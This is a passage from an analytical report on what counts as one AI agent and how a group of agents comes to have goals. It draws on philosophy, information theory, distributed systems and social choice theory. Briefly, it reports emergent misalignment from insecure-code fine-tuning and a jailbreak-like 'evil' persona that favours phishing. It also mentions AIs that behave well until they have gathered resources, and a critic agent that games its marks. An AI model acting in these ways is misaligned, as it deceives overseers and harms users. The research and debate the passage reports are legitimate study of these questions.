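However, something can depend on a frame of reference and still be a matter of fact. A train can be moving at 100 km/h relative to the track and stationary relative to its passengers, and both descriptions are correct. The comparison isn't perfect, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues offer none for agency. Observers can still compare how well their frames predict behaviour.

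Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or by searching for goals inside a network. MacDermott and colleagues hoped that understanding a network's internal algorithms might eventually show which variables its goals concern, but Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is also hard to say what counts as a goal in accounts based on internal mechanisms. They propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

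They are right if "objective" means free of any choice by the observer, and Orseau and colleagues would agree. But two observers can agree to block an agent's usual way of renewing a certificate and see whether it finds another, and neither can decide what the agent will do. If they disagree about which system they are testing, such as one instance or the whole swarm it belongs to, both may predict well and still ascribe different goals.

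## Where one AI agent ends and another begins

An instance and a swarm are only two of the units a tester could have in mind. By "an AI agent" people may mean any of these:

- the *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that every copy of a model shares
- a *physical instance*, a particular machine running the model
- a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs one conversation, on whatever machines
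- a *thread*, a conversation that continues even if another model takes it over
- a *persona*, a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant
- the model together with its tools and stored notes
- the whole organisation of agents working on a job

In this example, the agent that looks after a charity's website begins as one conversation and one file of notes. The table shows what becomes of the agent under each unit after four possible events.

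| Unit | The host moves it to another machine | Someone copies it and both copies carry on | The provider replaces the model mid-conversation | Someone merges both copies' notes for a fresh instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same agent | One agent | New agent | Same agent |
| Physical instance | New agent | Two, if on two machines | New agent | Depends on the machine |
| Virtual instance | Same agent | Two agents | New agent | New agent |
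| Thread | Same agent | Two agents | Same agent | No clear answer |
| Persona of one model | Same agent | One agent | New agent | Same agent |
| Model, tools and notes | Same agent | Two, unless they share the notes | Same agent with a new part | One agent with two pasts |
| Organisation | Same agent | One agent with an extra member | Same agent | Same agent |

There is some reason to count each unit as an agent. Developers train and withdraw weights. A machine is the only unit on the list that someone can physically unplug. A virtual instance contains the user's request, and a thread matches the user's impression of talking to the same thing throughout. Personas explain why separate conversations have the same manner. The notes carry the charity's deadline from one day's instance to the next, and an organisation may pursue a goal that no member could reach alone.

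### What people talk to

The philosopher David Chalmers favours the conversation thread as the unit. In the abstract for his Simons Foundation seminar, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the things people talk to as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, each tied to the memory of one conversation. He uses the prefix to set aside whether the beliefs are real. According to the notice for his *Selfridge Lecture* at Lehigh University, that talk would include a comparison with the television series *Severance*, whose office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

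*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasoning. He wants something that processes our messages and writes the replies, lasts through the conversation, has coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have, and forms a single system. Weights fit these criteria poorly because they stay the same throughout a conversation and produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Machines also fit poorly, because one conversation can move between several of them and a single chip may process several conversations at once.

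A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, compares the thread to an Amazon shopping cart, which is one real cart even though many machines around the world maintain it. The comparison is a good argument that a lasting thing doesn't need lasting hardware, but it doesn't help with goals, since a shopping cart has none.

Jonathan Birch rejects all these units. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. He thinks this is too little to make a lasting individual, so the user's impression of one is an illusion. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue the opposite, that the characters people talk to may plausibly have minds.

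Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch with details of how language models work. A model computes and stores sets of numbers for every token it reads or writes, and parts called attention heads retrieve the relevant ones at each later step. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 connections, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of these connections carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal feature for "rabbit" became active before the model had written any of the new line, and the line ended with "rabbit".

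A different model can't use this store. If the provider switches models halfway through the line, the new model has to reprocess the transcript with its own weights and may plan to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds here, while Chalmers counts one thread. When the same model moves to another server, the new server usually rebuilds the store from the transcript too, but the same weights produce nearly the same numbers, including the plan for "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin accept that one could call this either one interrupted virtual instance or a new instance that reconstructs its predecessor's history.

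This helps Birch more than they acknowledge. If the same weights can rebuild the plan from the transcript, then the transcript and the weights already determine everything in the store, apart from rounding errors. The remaining dispute is whether the link between two steps must itself be stored or can be a method for reconstructing what was stored. Someone who only wants to know the agent's goal doesn't need to settle this, because the rebuilt agent aims for the same rhyme.

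### When the character changes

A system's apparent goals can also change while the model and the conversation stay the same, for example when a user *jailbreaks* the model (gets it to drop its restrictions). Beckmann and Butlin therefore think personas may be better units, and they cite evidence that personas have a definite basis inside the network. After researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave malicious answers to half of a set of questions unrelated to code. A version trained on secure code gave no malicious answers.

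Another group had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. In Gemma, just four directions in that activity accounted for 70% of the differences between characters. In all three models, the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

The finding most relevant to goals is that an internal signal tracking how much a model likes a task changes with the persona the model plays. The signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing e-mail when the model played the usual assistant, but strong for phishing when it played an "evil" persona. So a tester who ascribes one set of preferences to the weights will predict badly whenever the persona changes. Beckmann and Butlin propose two units that would account for this: a persona within one conversation, and a persona of one model across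 all its conversations.

But a persona gives an agent its character and values, while its task usually comes from the context. Two instances with the same helpful persona may be bidding against each other for rival customers. To work out what an agent is working towards, it is often better to treat the model and its notes together as the agent, because tomorrow's instance can learn about 31 December only from the notes.

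One can extend the unit further. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) argues that a model never produces a reply alone, since the interface, the instructions, the training texts and the people involved all shape it. That is true, but influence is a poor guide to where an agent ends, because the electricity company also influences every reply and is not part of the agent.

Beckmann and Butlin report a standard from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that is closer to the definition of an agent used here. Goldstein and Lederman look for the entity whose behaviour can be predicted well from a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system more than necessary. By this standard, the agent may be a conversation in one case and a swarm in another. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single answer that is correct for every purpose.

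### Agents in name only

A system may contain more agents than it appears to. It may also contain fewer, either because several work as one or because some of its "agents" are just steps in a program. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-agent Mark* that many systems described as multi-agent lack the features that originally defined the term in computer science, such as autonomy, social interaction and a structured environment. They warn that researchers who borrow the vocabulary of multi-agent research without its theory may waste time on problems that field has already dealt with.

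A typical example might be a program that sends a draft to a "writer", then to a "critic", then to an "editor". All three are calls to the same model with different prompts, in an order the programmer fixed. The critic can't contact the editor, decline a draft or do anything between calls, so it is more like a set of instructions than a separate agent.

We can test this by changing what the critic's marks do. Suppose the program deletes any draft that the critic marks as weak, and we tell the critic so in the prompt. If it starts marking drafts differently in order to save them, it is choosing its marks for their effects, and we have some reason to count it as an agent. If the marks stay the same, it is simpler to describe the system as one program with a marking step. The number of names in a diagram doesn't settle the matter. Neither does the number of models, since one model can play several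 parts that pursue different ends.

### Edges in the flow of information

Some researchers hope to find an agent's edges without first asking about its goals, by looking at how information flows. The best-known tool is the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that screens a system off from its surroundings. Once we know the values of the blanket, the inside of the system gives us no further information about the outside:

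I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0

Here I is the information, in bits, that two things share. For the website agent, the blanket might be the reports it receives and the commands it sends. Someone with the full log of both would learn nothing more about the servers by examining the agent's internal state.

One difficulty is that too many systems have Markov blankets. In the story of the slow home network, we can draw one around each Claude instance, around all the agents working on the router, or around the whole household. Even a rock has one. A blanket may be necessary for being a separate agent, but we can't use it to decide which of these systems qualify.

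Whether a blanket exists can also depend on what the observer knows. Suppose two copies of a model have exchanged only harmless messages, and an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that training gave the model a habit of trying default passwords. If she inspects one copy for the habit, she also learns whether the other has it. For her, the copies share 1 bit of information that the messages don't account for, so the messages are not a blanket between them. For an engineer who already knows the weights, the shared information is 0 bits and the messages are a blanket. The copies are the same in both cases, but the first observer treats the weights as an unknown variable and the engineer treats them as a constant.

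Bruineberg and others make a general version of this criticism in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). They argue that blankets are features of a statistical model, and that treating them as physical boundaries requires further argument.

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), David Krakauer and others define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its own past into its future. The simplest measure of this is how much information the system's present state gives about its next state. A stricter measure excludes any information already available from the surroundings.

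The charity's agent shows the difference. Suppose tonight's instance is equally likely to decide to repair a server or to replace it, and writes its decision in the notes. Tomorrow's instance reads the notes and carries on.

- If the system is the succession of instances alone, tonight's state gives us 1 bit about tomorrow's. But the notes are then part of the surroundings and contain the same bit, so the stricter measure is 0.
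- If the system is the instances *and* the notes, the stricter measure is 1 bit, because nothing outside the system records the decision.

This is a reason to count the notes as part of the agent, and it agrees with what we would say about the agent's goal. However, a disk in a locked drawer would also score very well, because it carries information from its past into its future. The measure identifies things that last, so we still need a test of whether they pursue anything.

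Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that no physical system, and so no AI system, can know completely where it ends. They treat the boundary between a system and its environment as a mathematical construct, not a surface, and as something that exists only under some descriptions of the two. All the information that passes between system and environment has to fit on this boundary, like bits on a screen.

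Any process a system uses to interpret bits on its boundary has more working parts than the number of bits it reads, so it can't take in enough information to count its own parts. Fields and colleagues conclude that the system can't use the process to determine how much of the boundary the process reads, or what it would do with every possible input. The same limit applies when one part of a system observes another. Adding a supervisor doesn't help, because the supervisor is another part with the same limit. They compare this with Moore's theorem, which states that no finite series of experiments on a sealed box's inputs and outputs can establish what function the box computes.

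A swarm's coordinator can therefore never have a complete account of its own sub-agents. The result rules out only complete knowledge, so a coordinator can still read a log and find that it started seventeen copies. Fields and colleagues agree that systems can have rough models of themselves, but a coordinator can't prove from the inside that its rough model leaves nothing out.

### How far apart the parts can be

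No agent can respond as a whole faster than signals can cross it, so distance limits how unified a system can be, however it is described. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* compares this with the human brain, which takes about 100 milliseconds to respond, partly because of its size and the speed of its nerves.

The time a signal takes matters only relative to the time a decision takes. The table shows how many decisions one part of a system could make while it waits for an answer from another. It assumes that signals travel at about 200,000 km per second through optical fibre on Earth and 300,000 km per second by radio to Mars. The language-model agent takes 10 seconds per step, and the control program makes a thousand decisions a second.

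| Distance between the parts | Time for question and answer | Steps by the language-model agent | Decisions by the control program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m, across a large building | 1 microsecond | 0.0000001 | 0.001 |
| 20,000 km, to the other side of the Earth | 0.2 seconds | 0.02 | 200 |
| 55 million km, to Mars at its nearest | 6 minutes | 37 | 370,000 |
| 400 million km, to Mars at its farthest | 44 minutes | 270 | 2.7 million |

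A swarm of language-model agents can therefore spread over the whole Earth and still consult every member before every step, which slows it by about 2%. A control program spread over the same distance can't do this, and neither system can if part of it is on Mars.

Distant sites can easily send each other finished text, but they can't share the computation inside one instance at a useful speed. If each of Llama 3 70B's 80 layers were split between New York and California, 4,000 km apart, and the two halves exchanged results once per layer, each exchange would take 20 milliseconds. Each token would then take 1.6 seconds, and a reply of 500 tokens would take 13 minutes, not counting the time for the computation itself. If the two halves were in the same building, the delays for the whole reply would total about a fiftieth of a second.

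An agent can avoid the delay by placing copies of itself where it expects to need them, but then the copies have to agree. According to Brewer's *CAP theorem*, a system that keeps the same data in several places cannot guarantee all three of consistency (every copy has the same data), availability (every copy responds to every request) and tolerance of a break in the network. Since networks do break, the practical choice is between consistency and availability.

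Suppose a company's purchasing agent has one copy in Leeds and one in Sydney, with a shared budget of £10,000. The cable connecting them fails, and each copy receives an urgent order for £8,000. If both wait for the cable to be repaired, they stay within budget but neither order goes out. If both buy, they spend £16,000. The company could have given each copy £5,000 in advance. That would prevent overspending, but neither copy could fill its order, even though the full budget was enough for one.

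A second theorem shows that if even one member of such a group may fail, no procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement in finite time. In practice they can usually agree if they wait long enough, so acting as one agent makes the group slower to respond.

Even with a working connection, a copy on Mars has to make a decision alone if it can't wait the 44 minutes that a reply from Earth can take. If a company ran one copy on each planet, the two could act as a single agent when setting next year's budget and as two agents when dealing with a burst pipe. They could still have the same goal, since sharing a goal doesn't require a signal, but they couldn't act on the same information when a decision was urgent.

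### Which human, and which agent

Courts have to decide cases before philosophers agree on what counts as one AI agent. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity a court might need to establish. *Thin identity* connects each action by an AI to a human who is responsible for it. *Thick identity* sorts AIs into stable units, each with a coherent set of goals.

Banks already face a version of the thin problem when they must check their customers' identities. The problem is harder with AIs because starting another instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity, and anyone who might be liable has a reason to make the trail hard to follow. Finding the human isn't enough, because the owner may be bankrupt, abroad or dead, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. Arbel and colleagues ask us to imagine a law that can hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees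 goes on a murderous rampage. Punishing the employer is sometimes right, but the employee is best placed to prevent the crime.

They give six reasons why thick identity is difficult:

- A swarm may not divide into clear bundles of beliefs and desires.
- Models from different companies can work together seamlessly.
- An agent can gradually change its weights, prompt and context, like a ship whose crew replaces it plank by plank.
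- Some instances last only as long as one small task, and others for years.
- A copy may include the weights alone, or the prompt and the conversation too, so it may inherit only part of the original's psychology.
- Outsiders must infer goals from behaviour, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

They propose to have the AIs do the sorting, through a new kind of company called the *A-corp*, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. One AI manager would start with a secret digital key, and anything done with that key would legally be the company's act. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A public register would name the owners, which would solve the problem of thin identity.

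Thick identity is supposed to emerge because an AI needs money and computing power to achieve anything. Suppose one Claude instance holds the key and aims to book its user a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first has good reason not to give the second free use of the company's money, though it might let the second look up taxis to the airport. Managers would therefore share real power only with AIs that have the same goals, and companies whose managers chose badly would lose their money and close. Over time, Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like one agent, without anyone having to count the AIs inside it.

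The key-and-permission part resembles the divided budget in Leeds and Sydney, and similar software already controls access to company systems. The prediction about goals is untested, but Arbel and colleagues answer several objections to it. They reply to the charge that they treat AIs like people by saying that they assume only goal-directed behaviour, not fear or desire. Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do harm. They reply that an A-corp's resources would at least be visible, and that courts could seize them. That helps only if the courts act in time. Governments could tax A-corps that grew rich at people's expense, though this assumes that people would keep enough political power to do so.

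A manager would also have to judge other AIs' goals. Arbel and colleagues suggest that it might learn its own goals by introspection and assume that exact copies share them. The theorem by Fields and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the manager could be certain about this. Even if it were right, the copies could still be rivals, if each wants to achieve something *itself*. The proposal therefore also relies on bad managers going out of business.

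A more serious problem is how far into the future the AIs' goals reach. The FBI agents in the router story arrived three months after a job that took twenty minutes. If a Qwen agent's goal ended with the job, a fine on the company three months later would not affect how well the agent met that goal, so the threat of one would not deter it. The threat works only on managers who care about the company's future and police their sub-agents accordingly. But some safety researchers try to keep AI systems from having such long-term goals by training them on short episodes. The more that training succeeds, the less the law would deter the AIs themselves.

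Human firms can stay solvent for decades while their departments fight over budgets and their staff work mainly for the wages, so a company's survival doesn't show that its members want the same things. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hire AIs on similar terms, letting them use some of the company's resources for their own purposes. A court could then fine the A-corp as a single unit even though many of the AIs inside it had their own goals.

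## How the goals of members combine into a goal of the group

A company whose staff want different things can still have a goal of its own, according to a theory by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for an agent of any kind:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
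- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs.

A group that itself meets all three conditions is a *collective agent* (List's term is "group agent"). The conditions don't require any particular material. List describes three kinds of hardware that agency can run on: biological in animals, electronic in robots, and social in firms, courts and states. On this view, a corporation is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people. A swarm of AI agents would run on both social and electronic hardware. Its beliefs might be stored in a shared file of notes and its goal in the user's instruction, while the instances carry out its actions.

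List tests whether a group is an agent by asking whether we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Economists explain firms by assuming that they maximise profit, and political scientists model the Cold War as a game between two states. This is close to Dennett's test, except that List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency and defines agency by the three features. Pedestrians on the same street fail the test. So do villagers who build a bridge together, because each villager's own reasons explain everything that happens. A hundred AI agents that each answer one customer's e-mails would fail for the same reason. A group whose members disagree can still pass, as long as we need the group's goal to explain what it does.

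### What the members must have in mind

Philosophers in another tradition start from the members and ask what each must intend for them to be acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives an example from John Searle. People scattered around a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. Only the dancers are acting together, and Searle attributes the difference to a "we-intention" that each dancer has. He thinks this is a basic attitude that can't be built out of ordinary intentions. It is also held by an individual, so someone can intend that *we* push a stalled car even if the other person is only leaning on it to stretch.

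Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary intentions. If you and I share an intention to paint a house, each of us intends that we paint it and that our more detailed plans fit together. If I plan to paint it green all over and you plan to paint it purple, and neither of us is willing to adjust, we don't share the intention. Margaret Gilbert holds that shared intention requires a joint commitment. Each person openly expresses readiness to be committed along with the others, and nobody can then drop out without the others' agreement. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues that accounts like Bratman's struggle to explain why people who act together have obligations to one another.

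All three require more of the members than List does. The encyclopedia describes a graduate student who works on rockets because the United States has increased funding for physics to win the space race. The student wants a career and a mortgage and doesn't care about the race, but the United States could still have the goal of winning it. Conversely, two people who share an intention to paint a house needn't form a third agent.

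In the story of the slow home network, a Qwen agent that surveys nearby access points may not know about the effort to speed up the connection. It then shares no intention with the Claude instance that gave it the task, but the swarm can still be a collective agent. Bratman's theory wasn't meant for such a case, because *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman, 2008) restricts it to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, and a swarm whose coordinator hands out the work is more like the orchestra.

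Bratman's condition is still useful for instances that work as equals, because a tester can check it. Suppose one instance plans to measure the network at 3 p.m. and another plans to restart the router at the same time. If the second moves the restart after learning of the measurement, it is adjusting its plan to fit the other's.

### Judgments that most members reject

If members don't have to share the group's goal, something else must produce it. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes the philosopher Peter French's argument that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules turn individuals' intentions into a corporate decision. But majority voting, an obvious decision rule, can give the group beliefs that contradict each other.

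Suppose three agents look after a charity's website and must decide whether to move it to a new host. They all agree that the site should move if the old host is about to fail *and* the new host is reliable, and should otherwise stay.

| | Old host is about to fail | New host is reliable | Site should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
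| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each agent is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Each of the four consistent sets of answers overrules a majority on at least one question. If the group accepts both premises and moves the site, it overrules two agents on the conclusion. If it rejects one premise and stays, it overrules two agents on that premise, and if it rejects both, it overrules two agents on each. The group could refuse to answer one of the questions, but then it would not have a complete set of reasons for its action.

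One solution is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. This group then moves the site although two of its three members think it should stay. With a third premise, such as "the charity can afford it", each member could reject a different premise. Each premise would still pass by two votes to one, so the group would move the site although *every* member thinks it should stay.

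According to List (2012), the dilemma is one example of a more general impossibility. If a group's beliefs are to be consistent, its belief about an issue can't in general depend only on what its members believe about that issue. For example, we could know how every member would vote on moving the site and still not know the group's view. List and Pettit see this impossibility as support for treating the group as an agent in its own right.

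The dilemma more firmly supports the narrower conclusion that a group's view can differ from each member's view. Someone who knows all the votes on the premises and the rule for combining them can predict the decision without mentioning any group attitude, though philosophers dispute whether group attitudes reduce to members' attitudes in this way. A short script could also count the votes and derive the conclusion, and nobody would call the script an agent. Better evidence of agency would be that the group acts on what it has accepted. For example, if it has accepted that the old host is about to fail, it would also copy its data off that host and stop paying for it in advance.

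Identical copies of a model that see the same evidence and answer in the same way can't produce the dilemma, and they gain nothing by voting, because they agree on everything. List explains Condorcet's jury theorem in *Social Choice Theory*: a majority is more reliable than its members if each is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Five independent agents that are each right 70% of the time have a correct majority 84% of the time, but five copies that make the same mistakes are still right only 70% of the time.

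### Preferences that go round in a circle

Voting can spoil a group's goals as well as its beliefs. Say the three agents have £50 left, enough for a backup, a security certificate or a faster disk. They rank the options like this:

- Agent 1: backup, certificate, disk
- Agent 2: certificate, disk, backup
- Agent 3: disk, backup, certificate

Two of the three members prefer the backup to the certificate, two prefer the certificate to the disk, and two prefer the disk to the backup. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. No utility function fits them, because the backup's utility would have to be higher than itself. If the group had the backup and voted on each offer in turn, it would pay £1 to swap the backup for the disk, £1 to swap the disk for the certificate, and £1 to swap the certificate for the backup.

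The group can still reach a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. But the order of the votes decides the result:

| First vote | Winner | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| Backup or certificate | Backup | Disk |
| Certificate or disk | Certificate | Backup |
| Disk or backup | Disk | Certificate |

The group's purchase of the disk would reflect which question came up first, but an observer might infer from it that the group's goal was a fast website.

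With only two options this can't happen, and majority voting has a strong claim to be the right rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only one that works for every combination of votes, treats the voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds when somebody switches sides. With three or more options there is no equally good rule. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem concerns methods that turn any set of individual rankings into a coherent group ranking. It says that no such method can do all of the following:

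- rank one option above another whenever every member does
- rank any two options using only how the members rank those two
- avoid making one member a dictator

Giving points for each position is one way to avoid circles. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the backup, the certificate and the disk all tie on three points. If the shop runs out of disks, the backup beats the certificate by two first places to one. The group's preference between the backup and the certificate therefore depends on whether the members also rank the disk, even when they can't get it.

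If the agents are only choosing how much to spend, and each likes an amount less the further it is from its favourite, majority voting gives a coherent ranking without circles. Whether a group has coherent preferences can therefore depend on what it is deciding, even if its members and its voting rule stay the same.

### Adding up utilities

Rankings leave out how *much* each member prefers one option to another. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what follows if we include that information. His theorem makes four assumptions:

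- Each member maximises expected utility.
- The group does so too.
- Everyone agrees on the probabilities.
- Whenever all the members are indifferent between two options, so is the group.

The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions:

group utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices. Suppose agent 1 gives the backup a utility of 10 and the certificate 6, while agent 2 gives them 2 and 7. With equal weights, the certificate wins by 13 to 12. If agent 1's weight is twice as large, the backup wins by 22 to 19.

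The theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and doubling all of agent 1's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. Even "equal weights" therefore has no meaning until somebody chooses a common scale. The assumptions above also allow every member but one to have zero weight, so ruling out such a dictator requires a stronger condition.

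If a group does meet the theorem's conditions, its goal boundary follows from those of its members. Suppose one member cares only about the temperature of a server room and another only about the town near a dam. If both have positive weight, the group's utility depends on the room and the town. Similarly, the most patient member accounts for almost all of the value the group places on rewards far enough in the future. If one member has a discount factor of 0.9, another has one of 0.99, and the group weights them equally, the less patient member contributes less than 0.01% of the combined value of a reward 100 steps away.

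### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's third assumption, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, is often false. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show what goes wrong with the example of two gentlemen who may fight a duel at dawn. For each of them, winning is worth 1, losing (which is fatal) is worth −5, and calling off the duel is worth 0. Each believes that he has an 85% chance of winning. Each therefore expects

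0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.85 − 0.75 = **+0.10**

and prefers to fight. But whoever wins, one gets 1 and the other gets −5, so the two payoffs always add up to −4. A group that maximises the sum will call off the duel whatever probabilities it believes, and a group that respects unanimous preferences will let them fight.

Suppose two AI agents in one company can place opposite £1,000 bets on an exchange rate through a broker who charges each of them £50. Each agent is 85% sure that it is right and expects to make £650, so both vote for the bets. But the company is certain to lose £100, because the bets cancel out and it still pays both fees.

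Unequal weights don't solve the problem in general. Research since 1979 has shown that when members differ in both beliefs and utilities, a group can maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference only if one member is in effect a dictator. Mongin (2017, written in 1997) questions the unanimity requirement. He calls agreement like that of the duellists *spurious unanimity*, since they agree on what to do only because their disagreement about facts offsets their disagreement about values.

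Gilboa and his co-authors therefore ask the group to follow a unanimous preference between two options only when all the members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The duellists as a group might give each man a 50% chance of winning and call off the fight.

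A later proposal, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), counts a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. The first duellist should fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second should fight only if that chance is below 1/6. No probability satisfies both conditions, so their agreement to fight doesn't count.

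Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (*Theoretical Economics*, 2024) discusses people who agree only because they have different private information. Suppose a server will fail if its firmware is old and its load is heavy. One agent knows the firmware is old and gives a heavy load a 50% chance. The other knows the load is heavy and gives old firmware a 50% chance. Both put the probability of failure at 50%, but together they know enough to be certain the server will fail. AI agents can often avoid this problem by pooling what they know before they vote, provided they report it honestly and can identify what is relevant.

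There is a further problem if the group is to act as one agent over time. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, points out that a group that averages its members' probabilities doesn't learn from evidence as a rational individual would. In his version of the duel, the first man may be stronger, the second may be stronger, or the second may have a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%, so the averages are 50%, 10% and 40%. Then both learn that there is no better weapon:

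- If the *group* updates its averages, the chance that the first man is stronger rises to 0.5/0.6 = 83%.
- If the *men* update first, they put that chance at 94% and 50%, and the average is 72%.

With the utilities in Dietrich's example, the group should fight at 83% and shouldn't at 72%. A group like this can't rely on its own plans, and someone who understood the pattern could sell it a series of bets on which it was sure to lose money. Dietrich proves that, apart from some special cases, the only solution is to keep the weighted sum of utilities but combine the probabilities *geometrically*. If the members have equal weight, the group multiplies their probabilities for each possibility, takes the square root, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The group then reaches 80% by either route.

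A fully rational collective agent is possible in theory, but it needs a precise rule for combining its members' beliefs that few real groups follow. This matters less here because this report treats agency as a matter of degree. A swarm that occasionally reverses its plans may still be easier to predict as one agent than as many.

### Agents made of agents

These theorems start with agents at the bottom and a rule at the top. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, which he wrote as a conversation with Claude, asks for a theory in which the members and the group are the same kind of thing. He has in mind states made of citizens, corporations made of departments, and perhaps minds made of conflicting drives. He sets three requirements for a mathematical version:

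- It uses the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail.
- It can describe real situations, such as conflict between levels or a group that gains agency at its members' expense.
- Its objects represent goals and beliefs.

Such a theory could describe a corporation whose goal is to make its employees more loyal, or a group that treats its members kindly. Kulveit sees promise in *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience that describes both goals and beliefs as predictions, but he doesn't claim to have the formalism he wants. He also doesn't have a satisfactory answer to what makes something a real higher-level agent, so for now he falls back on Dennett's test.

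A reviewer of his post offers a toy model. Two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. We may ascribe intent to a choice if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best one. Suppose both agents toss coins. Each of them can have intent, for example if it wants to match the other and believes that the other would foil any choice of heads or tails. But the pair can't, because tossing two coins gives each of the four results a probability of a quarter. The expected utility of tossing is therefore the average of the four, and choosing the best of them is always at least as good.

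If both agents choose heads, the pair has intent in this sense, since it may want two heads. The model is very permissive, because two strangers who chose heads in different cities would also have intent as a pair, although neither affected the other. The reviewer calls the model extremely simplistic and offers it only as a starting point.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches the same problem through Harsanyi's theorem. He introduced a coalitional view of agents in *Coalitional agency* and later sketched a theory based on it. If Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible and merge into one agent whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs, that agent gives all the cake to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, the merged agent doesn't care who gets it. It can't prefer a fair coin toss either, because an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers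 a gamble to both of its possible results.

One reply is that Alice and Bob should be happy with equal weights. The merged agent would give cake to whoever was cheaper to supply, so each could expect more on average than by staying separate. Ngo answers that this gives both a reason to lie about their costs, and gives the loser a reason to leave once it is clear they will get no cake.

He therefore suggests that members would bargain over a decision procedure that each does best by following honestly, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. In his sketch, members bet on what will happen in a prediction market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on values. The market's prices would be the group's beliefs, and the result of the vote would be its goals. One voting method he favours picks each member's favourite with a probability equal to that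 member's share of the votes. In the example of the three agents and the £50, each purchase would have a one-in-three chance. This avoids the circle, but members who can bargain over their votes have a reason to start from extreme positions.

Honesty is less of a problem among copies that all want the same outcome, since none of them gains by deceiving the others. It becomes a problem when each copy has a goal about itself, such as one that mentions "my server", or when models from different companies work together.

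Ngo's central hypothesis is that bargaining among ideal agents would often lead to something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. He hasn't proved it, and he describes the work as vague and tentative. Without a proof, we can't rule out that a coalition's procedure will produce decisions that no set of beliefs and goals explains. His sketch also assumes that members already know they are forming a coalition, so an observer can't use it to work out which programs exchanging messages on a network belong to one.

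## A causal test for a collective agent

An observer who can't tell which programs have agreed to work together can still check whether treating them as one agent predicts what they do. Jørgensen and colleagues made this check formal. Their test replaces the group in a causal model of the system with a single rational agent. The group passes if the simpler model still gives the right results, both when the system runs undisturbed and after someone changes part of it from outside. Researchers call such a model a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one.

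The group's members don't need to share an intention, think about one another's minds or know that they form a group. This makes the test closer to Dennett's approach than to Bratman's.

### Rules that respond to other rules

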